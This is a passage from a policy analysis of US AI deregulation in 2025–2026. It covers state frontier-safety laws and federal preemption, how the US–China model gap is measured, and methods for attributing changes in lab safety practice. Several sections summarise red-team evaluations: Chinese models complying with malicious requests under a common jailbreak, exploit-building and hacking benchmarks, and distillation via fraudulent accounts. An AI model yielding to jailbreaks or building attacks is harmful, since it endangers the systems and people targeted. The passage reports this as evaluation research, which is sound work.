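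The threat of losing federal money probably mattered as well. Legislators in Missouri worried that an AI liability bill would cost the state $900 million in broadband funds. A threat that large can work even when few people expect the government to carry it out. If the legislators saw only a 10% chance of losing the money, the expected cost of passing the bill was still $90 million. Commerce may even have strengthened the threat by not publishing its list, since no state could be sure that its own bill was safe.

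Most of these states have Republican legislatures, where a call from the White House has more influence. One exception is Virginia, where Democrats controlled the government in 2026. MultiState found that legislators there held back on AI bills because of the broadband funds. Party loyalty can't explain that decision, so the executive order had some effect beyond Trump's allies.

### The bills in Congress

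Only Congress can clearly override state laws, and its proposals have become more favorable to the states. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. States could not have passed new laws of this kind or enforced existing ones, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, federal law would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI."

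Obernolte and Trahan followed their June draft with the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The bill would leave alone general state laws, rules for companies that use AI, and protections for minors. But it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill was narrower than the June draft overall, but it offered little extra protection to the state laws that matter most for catastrophic risk.

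That changed on November 19, when Trahan published a revised outline with "floor preemption," under which federal law would set a minimum and stronger state laws would remain in force. Transformer reported in December that two rival proposals, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also keep stronger state laws in force. None of the three had become law by December 4. Congress has moved slowly on AI bills throughout. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House. Democrats will control the House from January, which makes a broad ban on state laws less likely for at least two years.

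A federal minimum standard, known as floor preemption, would still cause arguments about which laws are stronger. For example, it would be unclear which was stronger if federal law required a confidential incident report within 24 hours and a state required a public one within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide such cases. If a company could ask a court to suspend the state law during the dispute, floor preemption could weaken some of the laws it is meant to protect.

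### Scoring five laws

A simple scale can show how far each law has come:

- 0 points if a court struck it down or legislators dropped it;
- 1 point if a legislator has introduced it;
- 2 points if the state has enacted it;
- 3 points if it is in force;
- 4 points if the state has enforced it against a developer.

A law loses a point if lawmakers removed or sharply weakened one of its major provisions. The score should apply only to the parts of a law that concern frontier models, because otherwise Tennessee would get credit for its chatbot rules. Colorado is in the table for comparison.

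| Law or bill | Bears on catastrophic risk | Position in early December 2026 | Score | Main source of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | In force, weakened before passage | 2 | Technology companies |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Enacted, weakened before the governor signed it | 1 | Governor and technology companies |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Enacted | 2 | None known to have changed it |
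| Tennessee SB 2171, frontier rules | Yes | Dropped | 0 | White House |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Very little | Enacted, then replaced with a weaker law | 1 | Businesses, xAI and the Justice Department |

California and New York each lose a point for changes that had little to do with federal pressure. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, and Governor Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million. The industry was already trying to soften state bills under Biden, when California's SB 1047 failed.

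Tennessee's is the only one of the four frontier measures that clearly failed because of federal pressure. The four outcomes are mixed evidence about how strong that pressure was. Suppose California, New York and Illinois had a 30% chance of enacting and keeping their laws if the pressure was strong, and an 80% chance if it was weak. The likelihood ratio is then 0.375. If a case like Tennessee's had a 90% chance of occurring under strong pressure and a 40% chance under weak pressure, its ratio is 2.25. The combined ratio is about 0.84, which would lower someone's confidence that the pressure was strong from 50% to 46%. The two results nearly cancel because the pressure was strong in some states and weak in others, so a single rating of strong or weak doesn't fit.

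The states where federal pressure was weak matter more for catastrophic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, and a safety framework written for one state covers the same models that people use in the other 49. A Tennessee law that copied SB 53 would have added another office to enforce similar duties and some insurance against repeal, but few new protections. Tracking the strictest duty that applies to each developer is therefore better than counting states. By that measure, the most important change since SB 53 is the audit requirement in Illinois, and the greatest loss would be the failure of a bill that demanded more than California does.

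### Bills that nobody introduced

The scale misses bills like that. A legislator who expects a fight with the White House may drop a safety requirement before publishing a draft, or write a bill about chatbots instead. In either case, researchers have no failed bill to count. Yager's public change of position was unusual, and federal pressure may have deterred many more legislators who never said so publicly.

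The total number of AI bills can't show whether the order discouraged frontier safety bills, because the total wouldn't change if legislators replaced those bills with chatbot bills. ABC News reported that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, which Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum took as a sign that the order hadn't discouraged them. But MultiState notes that most of the AI laws states have enacted either do little, such as setting up study committees, or impose no duties on companies that develop or use AI.

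A better test would count only bills that impose duties on frontier developers and record how demanding each one was when introduced. Researchers could then compare states that depend heavily on the broadband money with states that don't, before and after December 2025. If first drafts became weaker mainly in the states that depend on the money, that would be good evidence that the threat worked. Interviews with legislative staff could also help, since staff would know which provisions legislators had removed and why.

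Federal deregulation may also have provoked states to pass laws they would otherwise have left to Congress, which would have partly offset its effect. Some states said they were acting because Washington had not, and Trump's order made the lack of federal rules much more prominent. When asked about Trump's threat, the sponsor of the Illinois bill told the Associated Press, "we're pretty independent." This explanation is plausible for Illinois but weaker elsewhere, because New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act six months before the order and California's work on frontier laws began under Biden.

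A law can also remain in force and have no effect. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large developer the law covers. That is probably too small to affect when a developer releases a model. Public embarrassment and the risk of later lawsuits may deter companies more. After 11 months, it is hard to tell whether California's SB 53 deters anyone, partly because the state keeps incident reports confidential. Ziosi argues that early choices about which companies to cover and how much detail to require will affect how well the law works for years.

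### The case for a single national standard

A good federal law could protect people better than 50 state laws, so blocking state laws would not necessarily make a catastrophe more likely. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte argues for the FRONTIER Act on the grounds that developers need clear rules and the country needs uniform standards for audits, transparency and reporting. From January 2027, a developer could have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, under slightly different definitions. If ten states had such laws, safety staff might spend much of an emergency filing reports.

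National security is another reason for federal action. A stolen model or an engineered virus would not stay in one state, and the federal government has intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories and CAISI's testers, while New York's oversight office had one full-time hire in September. That month, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general also asked Congress for a comprehensive framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

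The argument is weaker against the existing state laws. They cover only a handful of very large companies and are so similar that complying with all three costs little compared with training a frontier model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a conservative think tank that usually favors light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. States can also try different approaches, so Congress can see whether Illinois's audits find anything useful before deciding whether to require them nationally.

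The effect of overriding state laws on risk depends largely on what replaces them. The 2025 moratorium would have removed them without setting any federal standard for frontier safety, so developers would have been bound only by their own promises. The June 2026 draft offered federal duties in exchange, so its effect would have depended on how those duties compared with SB 53 and who enforced them. A researcher who uses state laws as an indicator would therefore have to score any federal replacement on the same scale. If Congress overrode all three laws but required independent audits and 72-hour incident reports nationwide, the count of surviving state laws would fall to zero even though developers would face stricter rules than they do now.

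## What does the gap between US and Chinese AI show?

Independent tests in 2026 mostly put the best Chinese models about four to eight months behind the best American ones. By most measures, the American lead has held steady or shrunk since the deregulation began, which counts against the claim that lighter rules would widen it. But critics and defenders of the policy disagree about whether a wider lead would make a catastrophe less likely, so the gap alone can't show whether risk rose or fell.

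### The dispute over a wider lead

Defenders of the deregulation argue that a wide lead gives American developers time for caution. A company that is a year ahead can spend three months testing a dangerous model and still be nine months ahead. A lead also means that rival governments and people who download Chinese models get the same abilities later.

Critics argue that trying to stay ahead speeds up AI development in both countries, because American companies hurry, Chinese companies learn from American releases, and each government takes the other's progress as a reason to go faster. Chow reported in July 2026 that Chinese advances had intensified the pressure on American rivals (*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*).

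Defenders and critics of deregulation can each explain almost any change in the gap. If it narrows, defenders can call for fewer rules and critics can say that racing doesn't work. If it widens, defenders can claim success and critics can warn that Chinese developers will take more risks to catch up. Some theory supports the defenders' view of a wider gap. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a study from an AI safety research program, notes that in game-theoretic models, teams invest less in safety when they are nearly level.

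The gap also doesn't show when each country will reach a dangerous capability. Suppose that without a race the United States would reach it in January 2029 and China in January 2030, and that with a race they would reach it in January 2027 and July 2028. The race would widen the American lead from 12 months to 18, but the world would have two years less to prepare for the first model with that capability.

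Four kinds of evidence could help separate the two arguments.

| Evidence | Result that favors seeking a lead | Result that favors the critics |
|---|---|---|
| What American developers do with their lead | They hold back risky models for tests and repairs | They release models as soon as they can |
| Where Chinese developers get their abilities | Mostly from Chinese chips, data and researchers | Mostly from American models and chips |
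| When each country reaches a fixed level of ability | China reaches it later than it otherwise would | Both countries reach it earlier |
| Safeguards on Chinese models | Much weaker than American ones | About as strong as American ones |

### Lags in months and leads in percent

Epoch AI measures the gap by how long ago American models reached the best Chinese models' current score on its index. The lag has averaged 7 months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14. Every model at the frontier of the index in that period was American.

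Individual comparisons are much less certain than the average. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, scored 144.6, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini from seven and a half months earlier. But its uncertainty range ran from 141.0 to 147.2. The bottom of that range matches an American model from January 2025 and the top roughly matches one from July 2025, so the lag could have been from five to ten months. Epoch AI has adopted a new statistical method with better-justified ranges (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), but a change of a month or two in the lag after a single release still means little.

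Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), part of its 2026 AI Index, gives the gap as a percentage instead. It describes the gap as having "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. That figure comes from the Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026) gives the ratings as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for China's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, a difference of 39 points.

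Dividing 39 by 1,464 produces 2.7%, but the zero on this scale is arbitrary. If the Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, nothing about the models or the votes would change, yet the lead would become 8.4%. If it added 1,000 points, the lead would be 1.6%. Only the difference in points has a meaning, which is the chance that a voter prefers the American model:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

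Voters would therefore choose the American model about 56% of the time. This small advantage is weak evidence about dangerous abilities, because most voters ask everyday questions that both models answer well, and few could judge whether a model had found a serious flaw in an operating system. Stanford HAI also warns that a model may score well partly because it has been adapted to the Arena.

The Arena is the main measure on which the American lead seems to have grown under the deregulation. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts the lead at 0.4% in February 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Abiri's figure for the same month was 1.7%. A rise to 2.7% is hard to interpret because the starting point is uncertain and comes from an unusually good month for China.

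Other percentages have a different weakness. The gap between two models' test scores has to shrink as both approach the maximum of 100. Suppose a Chinese model scores 80 and an American one 90, and a year later they score 96 and 98. The gap has fallen from 10 points to 2, but the Chinese model still makes twice as many errors as the American one.

These choices can change the conclusion. SPAR compared three measures in March 2026 and found gaps from 1.4% to 6.8%. It also found that developers' own scores averaged 5.0 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. Comparing one company's own scores with independent scores for another can therefore create or hide a gap as large as the one being measured.

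### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI uses a statistical model that psychologists developed for exams. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI fits these values to all the results at once, so hard tasks can separate models that do equally well on easy ones. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which the odds of solving a task rise tenfold with every 400 points.

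CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged US AI by about eight months. The model scored 800, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it should have a 93% chance of solving one that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. The gap depended heavily on the test.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced high school mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
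| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Repairs to real software, from a public test | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning, from a mostly private test | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, from a private test | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

On mathematics alone, China appeared to have caught up. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of just two months. The company doesn't seem to have invented its scores, since CAISI reproduced one of them, but it chose tests on which its model did well. CAISI, by contrast, committed to its tests in advance.

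The next Chinese models came closer. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it comparable to an American model from December 2025 in overall ability and to one from February 2026 in hacking. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed by about six months overall and four in hacking.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but still well behind the leading American models. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of AISI's 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It also didn't gain full control of the target program in any of the 41 tasks that involved building attacks, whereas the best American models did so in 20 on average.

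CAISI's evaluations also support one part of the defenders' argument, that it matters who gets a dangerous ability first. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. GLM-5.2 did better, refusing most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused when testers asked it to build an attack step by step, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

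CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which wants to show American success. Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the 2025 results to announce that "American AI dominates." This is a reason to check CAISI's figures, and other evidence supports them fairly well. The British institute took part in the Kimi K3 tests, and Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag is only a month shorter than CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

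### The gap in autumn 2026

The latest figures mostly show a smaller gap. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the average gap at 10% to 15% in the year before June 2026 and at 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that this figure fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated that China's open-weight models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

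For catastrophic risk, the change matters most in hacking. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China concluded in a joint report that the assumption of a six-month lag "no longer holds" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April.

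Z.ai's own figures make this plausible. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the August model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. If Z.ai exaggerated by the five points that SPAR found typical, GLM-5.3 would still be ahead of GPT-5.5. The American lead in this ability would then have lasted four to five months, about the usual lag for open-weight models.

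The committees want Congress to act against Chinese AI, and American developers would benefit if it did, so both have reasons to stress the threat. The figures also cover only one ability. In July, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview in general ability until about March 2027.

That forecast is a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Most published gaps are backward-looking, the time since the leader had the follower's current ability. For Kimi K3, scaling01 calculated a backward-looking gap of about 5 months on Epoch AI's index but only 1.5 months on another popular index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The forward-looking gap to Mythos Preview was 11 months. The forward-looking gap estimates how long a new American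 ability will remain exclusive, but it is also the least certain figure.

The gap might now widen again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls, problems with Chinese chips and a crackdown on copying.

So far, the deregulation has not produced a clear and lasting increase in the US lead over China. Suppose there was a 60% chance of such an increase if the policy had substantially sped up American developers, and a 30% chance if it hadn't. The chance of seeing no increase would then be 40% in the first case and 70% in the second, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.57. Someone who was 50% confident that the policy had substantially sped up American developers would become about 36% confident.

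### The growing value of a month

A lag in months can shrink while the difference in ability stays the same. METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In March 2025 METR reported that this length was doubling every seven months, so a lag of seven months meant one doubling. In November 2026 it reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that pace, a lag of 3.6 months is one doubling, and a lag of seven months is 1.94 doublings (7/3.6), which means the leader can handle tasks 3.8 times as long.

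If the best American model can complete 24-hour tasks half the time, a Chinese model seven months behind would have the same success rate on tasks of about 12 hours at the older pace, but only about 6 hours at the newer one. A Chinese developer that cut its lag from seven months to four as the pace increased would gain nothing by this measure, because the American model could still complete tasks about twice as long. These estimates assume that Chinese models follow the same path as American ones, and METR's tasks mostly involve software.

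Whether the gap is better measured in months or in ability depends on the danger. A company that needs three months to repair its software cares how soon attackers will get a capable model. The difference in ability matters more to a general who fears being outmatched by a rival's AI on the day of a conflict. Faster progress could therefore leave defenders less time for repairs while increasing the American lead in ability.

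### Copying and unreleased models

Chinese developers owe some of their progress to American models. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to distill American models. Nobody outside the companies knows how much this helped. scaling01 calculates that Chinese models began to improve faster than American ones in autumn 2025. This could be because of distillation, and also because known methods are easier to reproduce than new ones are to discover.

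Copying matters for the argument over direction because it makes Chinese progress depend on American progress. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that policymakers should ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate abilities that China develops with its own computing power, talent and data from those it gets through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other American sources. If China makes most of its progress with its own resources, an American slowdown would quickly use up the lead. If most of the progress comes from American models, a slowdown would hold back both countries, and racing ahead gives Chinese developers more to copy.

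The crackdown on distillation offers a partial test. If the lag grows soon after American companies block the copying, Chinese models probably depended on it. Researchers would have to separate this from the effect of chip shortages, perhaps by comparing Chinese developers that relied on distillation with those that didn't. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* may already provide a hint, since it suggests distillation as a reason for the model's weak results in hacking. That would make sense if American safeguards blocked the answers a copier needed, though Moonshot may have focused on other skills.

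Theft could close the gap much faster, since someone who stole a model's weights would immediately have the whole model. Defenders of the deregulation therefore have their own reason to want strong security at American companies.

Unreleased models make the true American lead larger than public comparisons suggest. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The public got a model of the same class only on June 9, so an index based on public release dates would record this ability up to three and a half months late. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but scaling01 argues that American developers do more safety testing, which might add about a month to the true gap.

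The measured gap can therefore shrink because American companies are being careful. Bloomberg Intelligence reported its record low for June. Commerce had suspended access to Anthropic's best models for more than half of that month, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners. A narrow gap in public models may partly reflect developers or officials using the US lead to be cautious, as defenders say they should. Recording when each model finished training would help distinguish this caution from real Chinese progress.

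### Chips and computing power

The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took three months on Colossus 2 would take about three and a half years at the Chinese site, if both ran at full capacity and were equally efficient.

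Comparing two sites doesn't give the ratio of computing power between the two countries, since a developer can spread work across several data centers or rent computing power abroad. But even a much smaller national difference would matter, because computing power determines how many experiments researchers can run and how many copies of a model can work at once. If two countries had equally good models but one could run a million copies and the other 100,000, the first would be more powerful.

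The difference in capacity could also take longer to close than the lag in models. If China's largest sites tripled in capacity every year, they would need about two years and five months to match the present capacity of Colossus 2, and American companies would have built larger sites by then. Developers also have to spend more time adapting their models to Chinese chips, which often use different software systems, Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily.

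Chip export controls, which are a form of regulation, probably account for some of this gap. If the American lead in computing power lasts because the government restricts sales to China, the lead is poor evidence for deregulation. The 2025 policy was also inconsistent on export controls, since the Commerce Department declined to enforce Biden's worldwide licensing rule for chips. The controls could also become less effective over time, because they give Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own chips.

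### How American developers use the lead

Developers have used some of their lead to be cautious. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for about two months, and OpenAI paused twice, once for two weeks and once for 11 days. All three periods are shorter than a lead of four months, but Anthropic's restriction was longer than the 1.5-month lead that scaling01 calculated from the Artificial Analysis index. The choice of measure therefore affects how long developers seem able to hold back without losing their lead.

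These companies may care less about the lead over China than about competition at home. In March 2026 Anthropic had the top rating on the Arena at 1,503, followed by xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. Anthropic's 8-point lead means that voters would choose its model over xAI's about 51% of the time. A company in that position can't stop for three months without risking falling behind an American rival, even if every Chinese developer is half a year behind.

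Competition among American companies is a serious problem for the claim that a national lead gives the country time for safety. Several companies share the lead, and each has reason to use it before the others do. They could slow down together under an agreement or a federal rule, which is the situation tilmanr and Schaeffer have in mind when they ask whether China would catch up. In that case, a wide lead would let the US adopt strict safety rules with less risk of China catching up, and defenders of the deregulation would have to explain why it shouldn't.

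## Can any change be attributed to the 2025 deregulation?

Public evidence can't show how much of any change in AI safety since January 2025 came from the deregulation. Many other things changed in the same months, only a few companies build frontier models, and the policy affected all of them to some degree. The most direct link between US politics and a company's safety policy is a phrase in Anthropic's February 2026 announcement of a change to its policy, and the employee who led the change gave a different main reason for it.

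### What would have happened otherwise

The effect of a policy is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the policy. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it. People who argue about the 2025 deregulation often have different ones in mind:

- Biden's order could have stayed in force with nothing added.
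- Commerce could also have issued the quarterly reporting rule it had proposed.
- Congress could have passed binding safety standards.

The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a measure of safeguards stood at 50 in 2024 and 48 in 2026. If it would have stayed at 50 under Biden's order, the deregulation lowered it by 2 points. If competition would have pushed it down to 44 without the deregulation, the deregulation raised it by 4. If Congress would have passed standards that lifted it to 60, the deregulation lowered it by 12. Comparisons with Biden's order or the proposed reporting rule are the fairest, because both had been written. A comparison with a strict federal law assumes that Congress would have passed one, which it had never come close to doing.

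### Other causes in the same period

A confounder is another cause that changes an indicator at the same time as the policy, so its effect can be mistaken for the policy's. The main confounders pushed the indicators in different directions.

| Other cause | When it acted | Sign of it | Likely effect on safeguards, relative to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster capability growth | 2025, and more strongly in 2026 | METR's doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.6 | Weaker |
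| Investment and planned share sales | 2025 and 2026 | Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, and it filed to sell shares in October 2026 | Unclear: more money for safety, but more pressure to sell |
| Competition | Throughout, with a shock from DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 | Four leading developers weakened their pledges to pause | Weaker |
| European Union rules | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Developers published fuller safety frameworks | Stronger |
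| Customers and courts | 2025 and 2026 | Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots | Stronger, but mostly for other dangers |

Capability growth is probably the most important confounder. The length of task a model can complete grows about 3.3-fold a year at METR's older doubling time of seven months, and about tenfold at the newer one of 3.6 months. If a company needs six months to build a new safeguard, its models' task length grows 1.8-fold in that time at the older pace and 3.2-fold at the newer one. A safety team that worked just as hard in 2026 as in 2024 would therefore have fallen further behind even without the deregulation.

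Researchers can't simply adjust for this growth, because the deregulation may have caused some of it. If lighter rules helped companies build faster, comparing only models of equal ability would remove part of the policy's effect. But if the rules made no difference to speed, a comparison with no adjustment would attribute technical progress to the policy. The right method therefore depends on whether the deregulation sped up development, which is part of what researchers are trying to find out.

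The effects of competition are hard to separate from those of policy for a similar reason. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement. A federal rule that applied to every developer could have made those pledges easier to keep, so deregulation and competition may have jointly weakened them.

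European rules could have hidden harm from the deregulation. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, as OpenAI did, must give European regulators a safety framework that meets set criteria. The Future of Life Institute observed that five developers, including xAI and Meta, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A framework written for Europe usually covers the same models that Americans use. If American developers' practices stayed level after January 2025, the deregulation may have had no effect, or it may have lowered standards while European rules raised them by about the same amount.

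Customers and courts also gave companies reasons to be careful, though these had less to do with catastrophe. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, claiming that chatbots encouraged people who later killed themselves. Such cases could lead a company to hire more safety staff to protect vulnerable users, which would raise its total safety headcount without adding work on biological weapons or loss of control.

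### How danger changed the policy

Causation also ran the other way, because the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview helped change federal policy in spring 2026. On May 4, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House was considering ideas that were in the order Trump had revoked on his first day. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the government might formally vet all new models. On May 6, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a process in which companies would release models after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug," according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

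The order that Trump signed on June 2 was much weaker than that. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony in May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, after a few calls. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) linked the narrower June version to the software flaws that models like Mythos had exposed. So a dangerous capability prompted the policy change, and politics and industry pressure helped determine how far it went.

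Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute offered a different explanation. In the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he said the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic." Hostility toward Anthropic could help explain why officials suspended its models in mid-June, but it explains the May plans less well. Those plans covered every developer, and the White House was then also looking for ways to let agencies use Anthropic's new models. European officials were worried about Mythos too. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reported that, the day before Trump signed his order, the European Commission confirmed a deal for access to the model.

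Comparing incidents under light and strict rules can mislead if officials set the rules in response to danger. Suppose they keep rules light while models are weak and tighten them once models become dangerous. A researcher might count 10 serious escapes from test environments under the light rules and 30 under the strict ones, and wrongly conclude that strict rules cause escapes. Deregulation would look safe only because it coincided with weaker models.

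The policy also kept changing after June. On September 29, the administration announced a "super intelligence" order and an accord with industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Two weeks later, Conner called the government's arrangements a de facto licensing system. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that the new task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions."

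Policy also differed by type of risk. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, toward protecting systems from attack. By summer 2026 the government was paying close attention to hacking and much less to loss of control. A researcher who labels the whole year "regulated" or "deregulated" would therefore be wrong about either hacking or loss of control.

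### Standard methods and their obstacles

A researcher can't attribute all of the change in an indicator between 2024 and 2026 to the deregulation, because every cause in the table above also changed in those two years. A simple before-and-after comparison would be reasonable only if nothing else had changed.

An interrupted time series improves on this by taking the earlier trend into account. The researcher fits an equation such as:

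y = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T)

Here y is the indicator, t is time and T is the date of the policy. D is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The trend before the policy is a + b × t, c is the jump when the policy begins, and d is the change in slope afterward. Estimating b requires several measurements from before the policy, but most public measures of safety effort have one or none.

Even with a long data series, a researcher would need a clear date for when the policy began to affect companies. Trump won the election 76 days before revoking Biden's order, so a company that set its 2025 budget in December 2024 could already have planned for weaker rules. Another company might have changed course only after reading the Action Plan in July 2025. If safety spending fell in December 2024, a researcher who used January 20 as the starting date would count the fall as part of the old trend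 and underestimate the policy's effect.

Difference in differences uses a comparison group to remove changes that affect everyone. For American and Chinese developers, the calculation is:

effect = (US after − US before) − (China after − China before)

A difference-in-differences comparison assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, and that the policy did not affect the comparison group. Chinese developers don't meet the second condition because they copy American models and race against American companies. If the deregulation lowered safety scores by 0.3 points in the United States and 0.2 in China, the estimated effect would be only −0.1 instead of −0.3. Other comparison groups are also flawed, because European developers have their own new law and small American developers depend on the same investors and customers as large ones.

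A synthetic control uses a weighted mix of unaffected companies as the comparison group. The researcher chooses weights so that the mix matches an American company's history before the policy, then compares the two afterward. For example, "Anthropic without deregulation" might be 60% one foreign developer and 40% another. The method requires a long history from before the policy and foreign developers that resemble Anthropic, and neither is available.

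### A worked example: the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes an AI Safety Index that is a good test case because its first edition came out before the deregulation. That edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), used evidence collected through November 27, 2024, about three weeks after the election. Three more editions had come out by July 2026.

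For each edition, the institute's staff gather public documents and companies' survey answers. They sort this evidence into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Outside experts, who can weigh the evidence as they see fit, give each company a letter grade in each domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, then averages the experts' grades within each domain and averages the six domains.

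The table shows the overall scores. Google DeepMind is based in London but counts as American here because Google owns it. Zhipu AI and Z.ai are the same company.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
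| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average of the five US companies | 1.28 | 1.76 | 1.87 | 1.78 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
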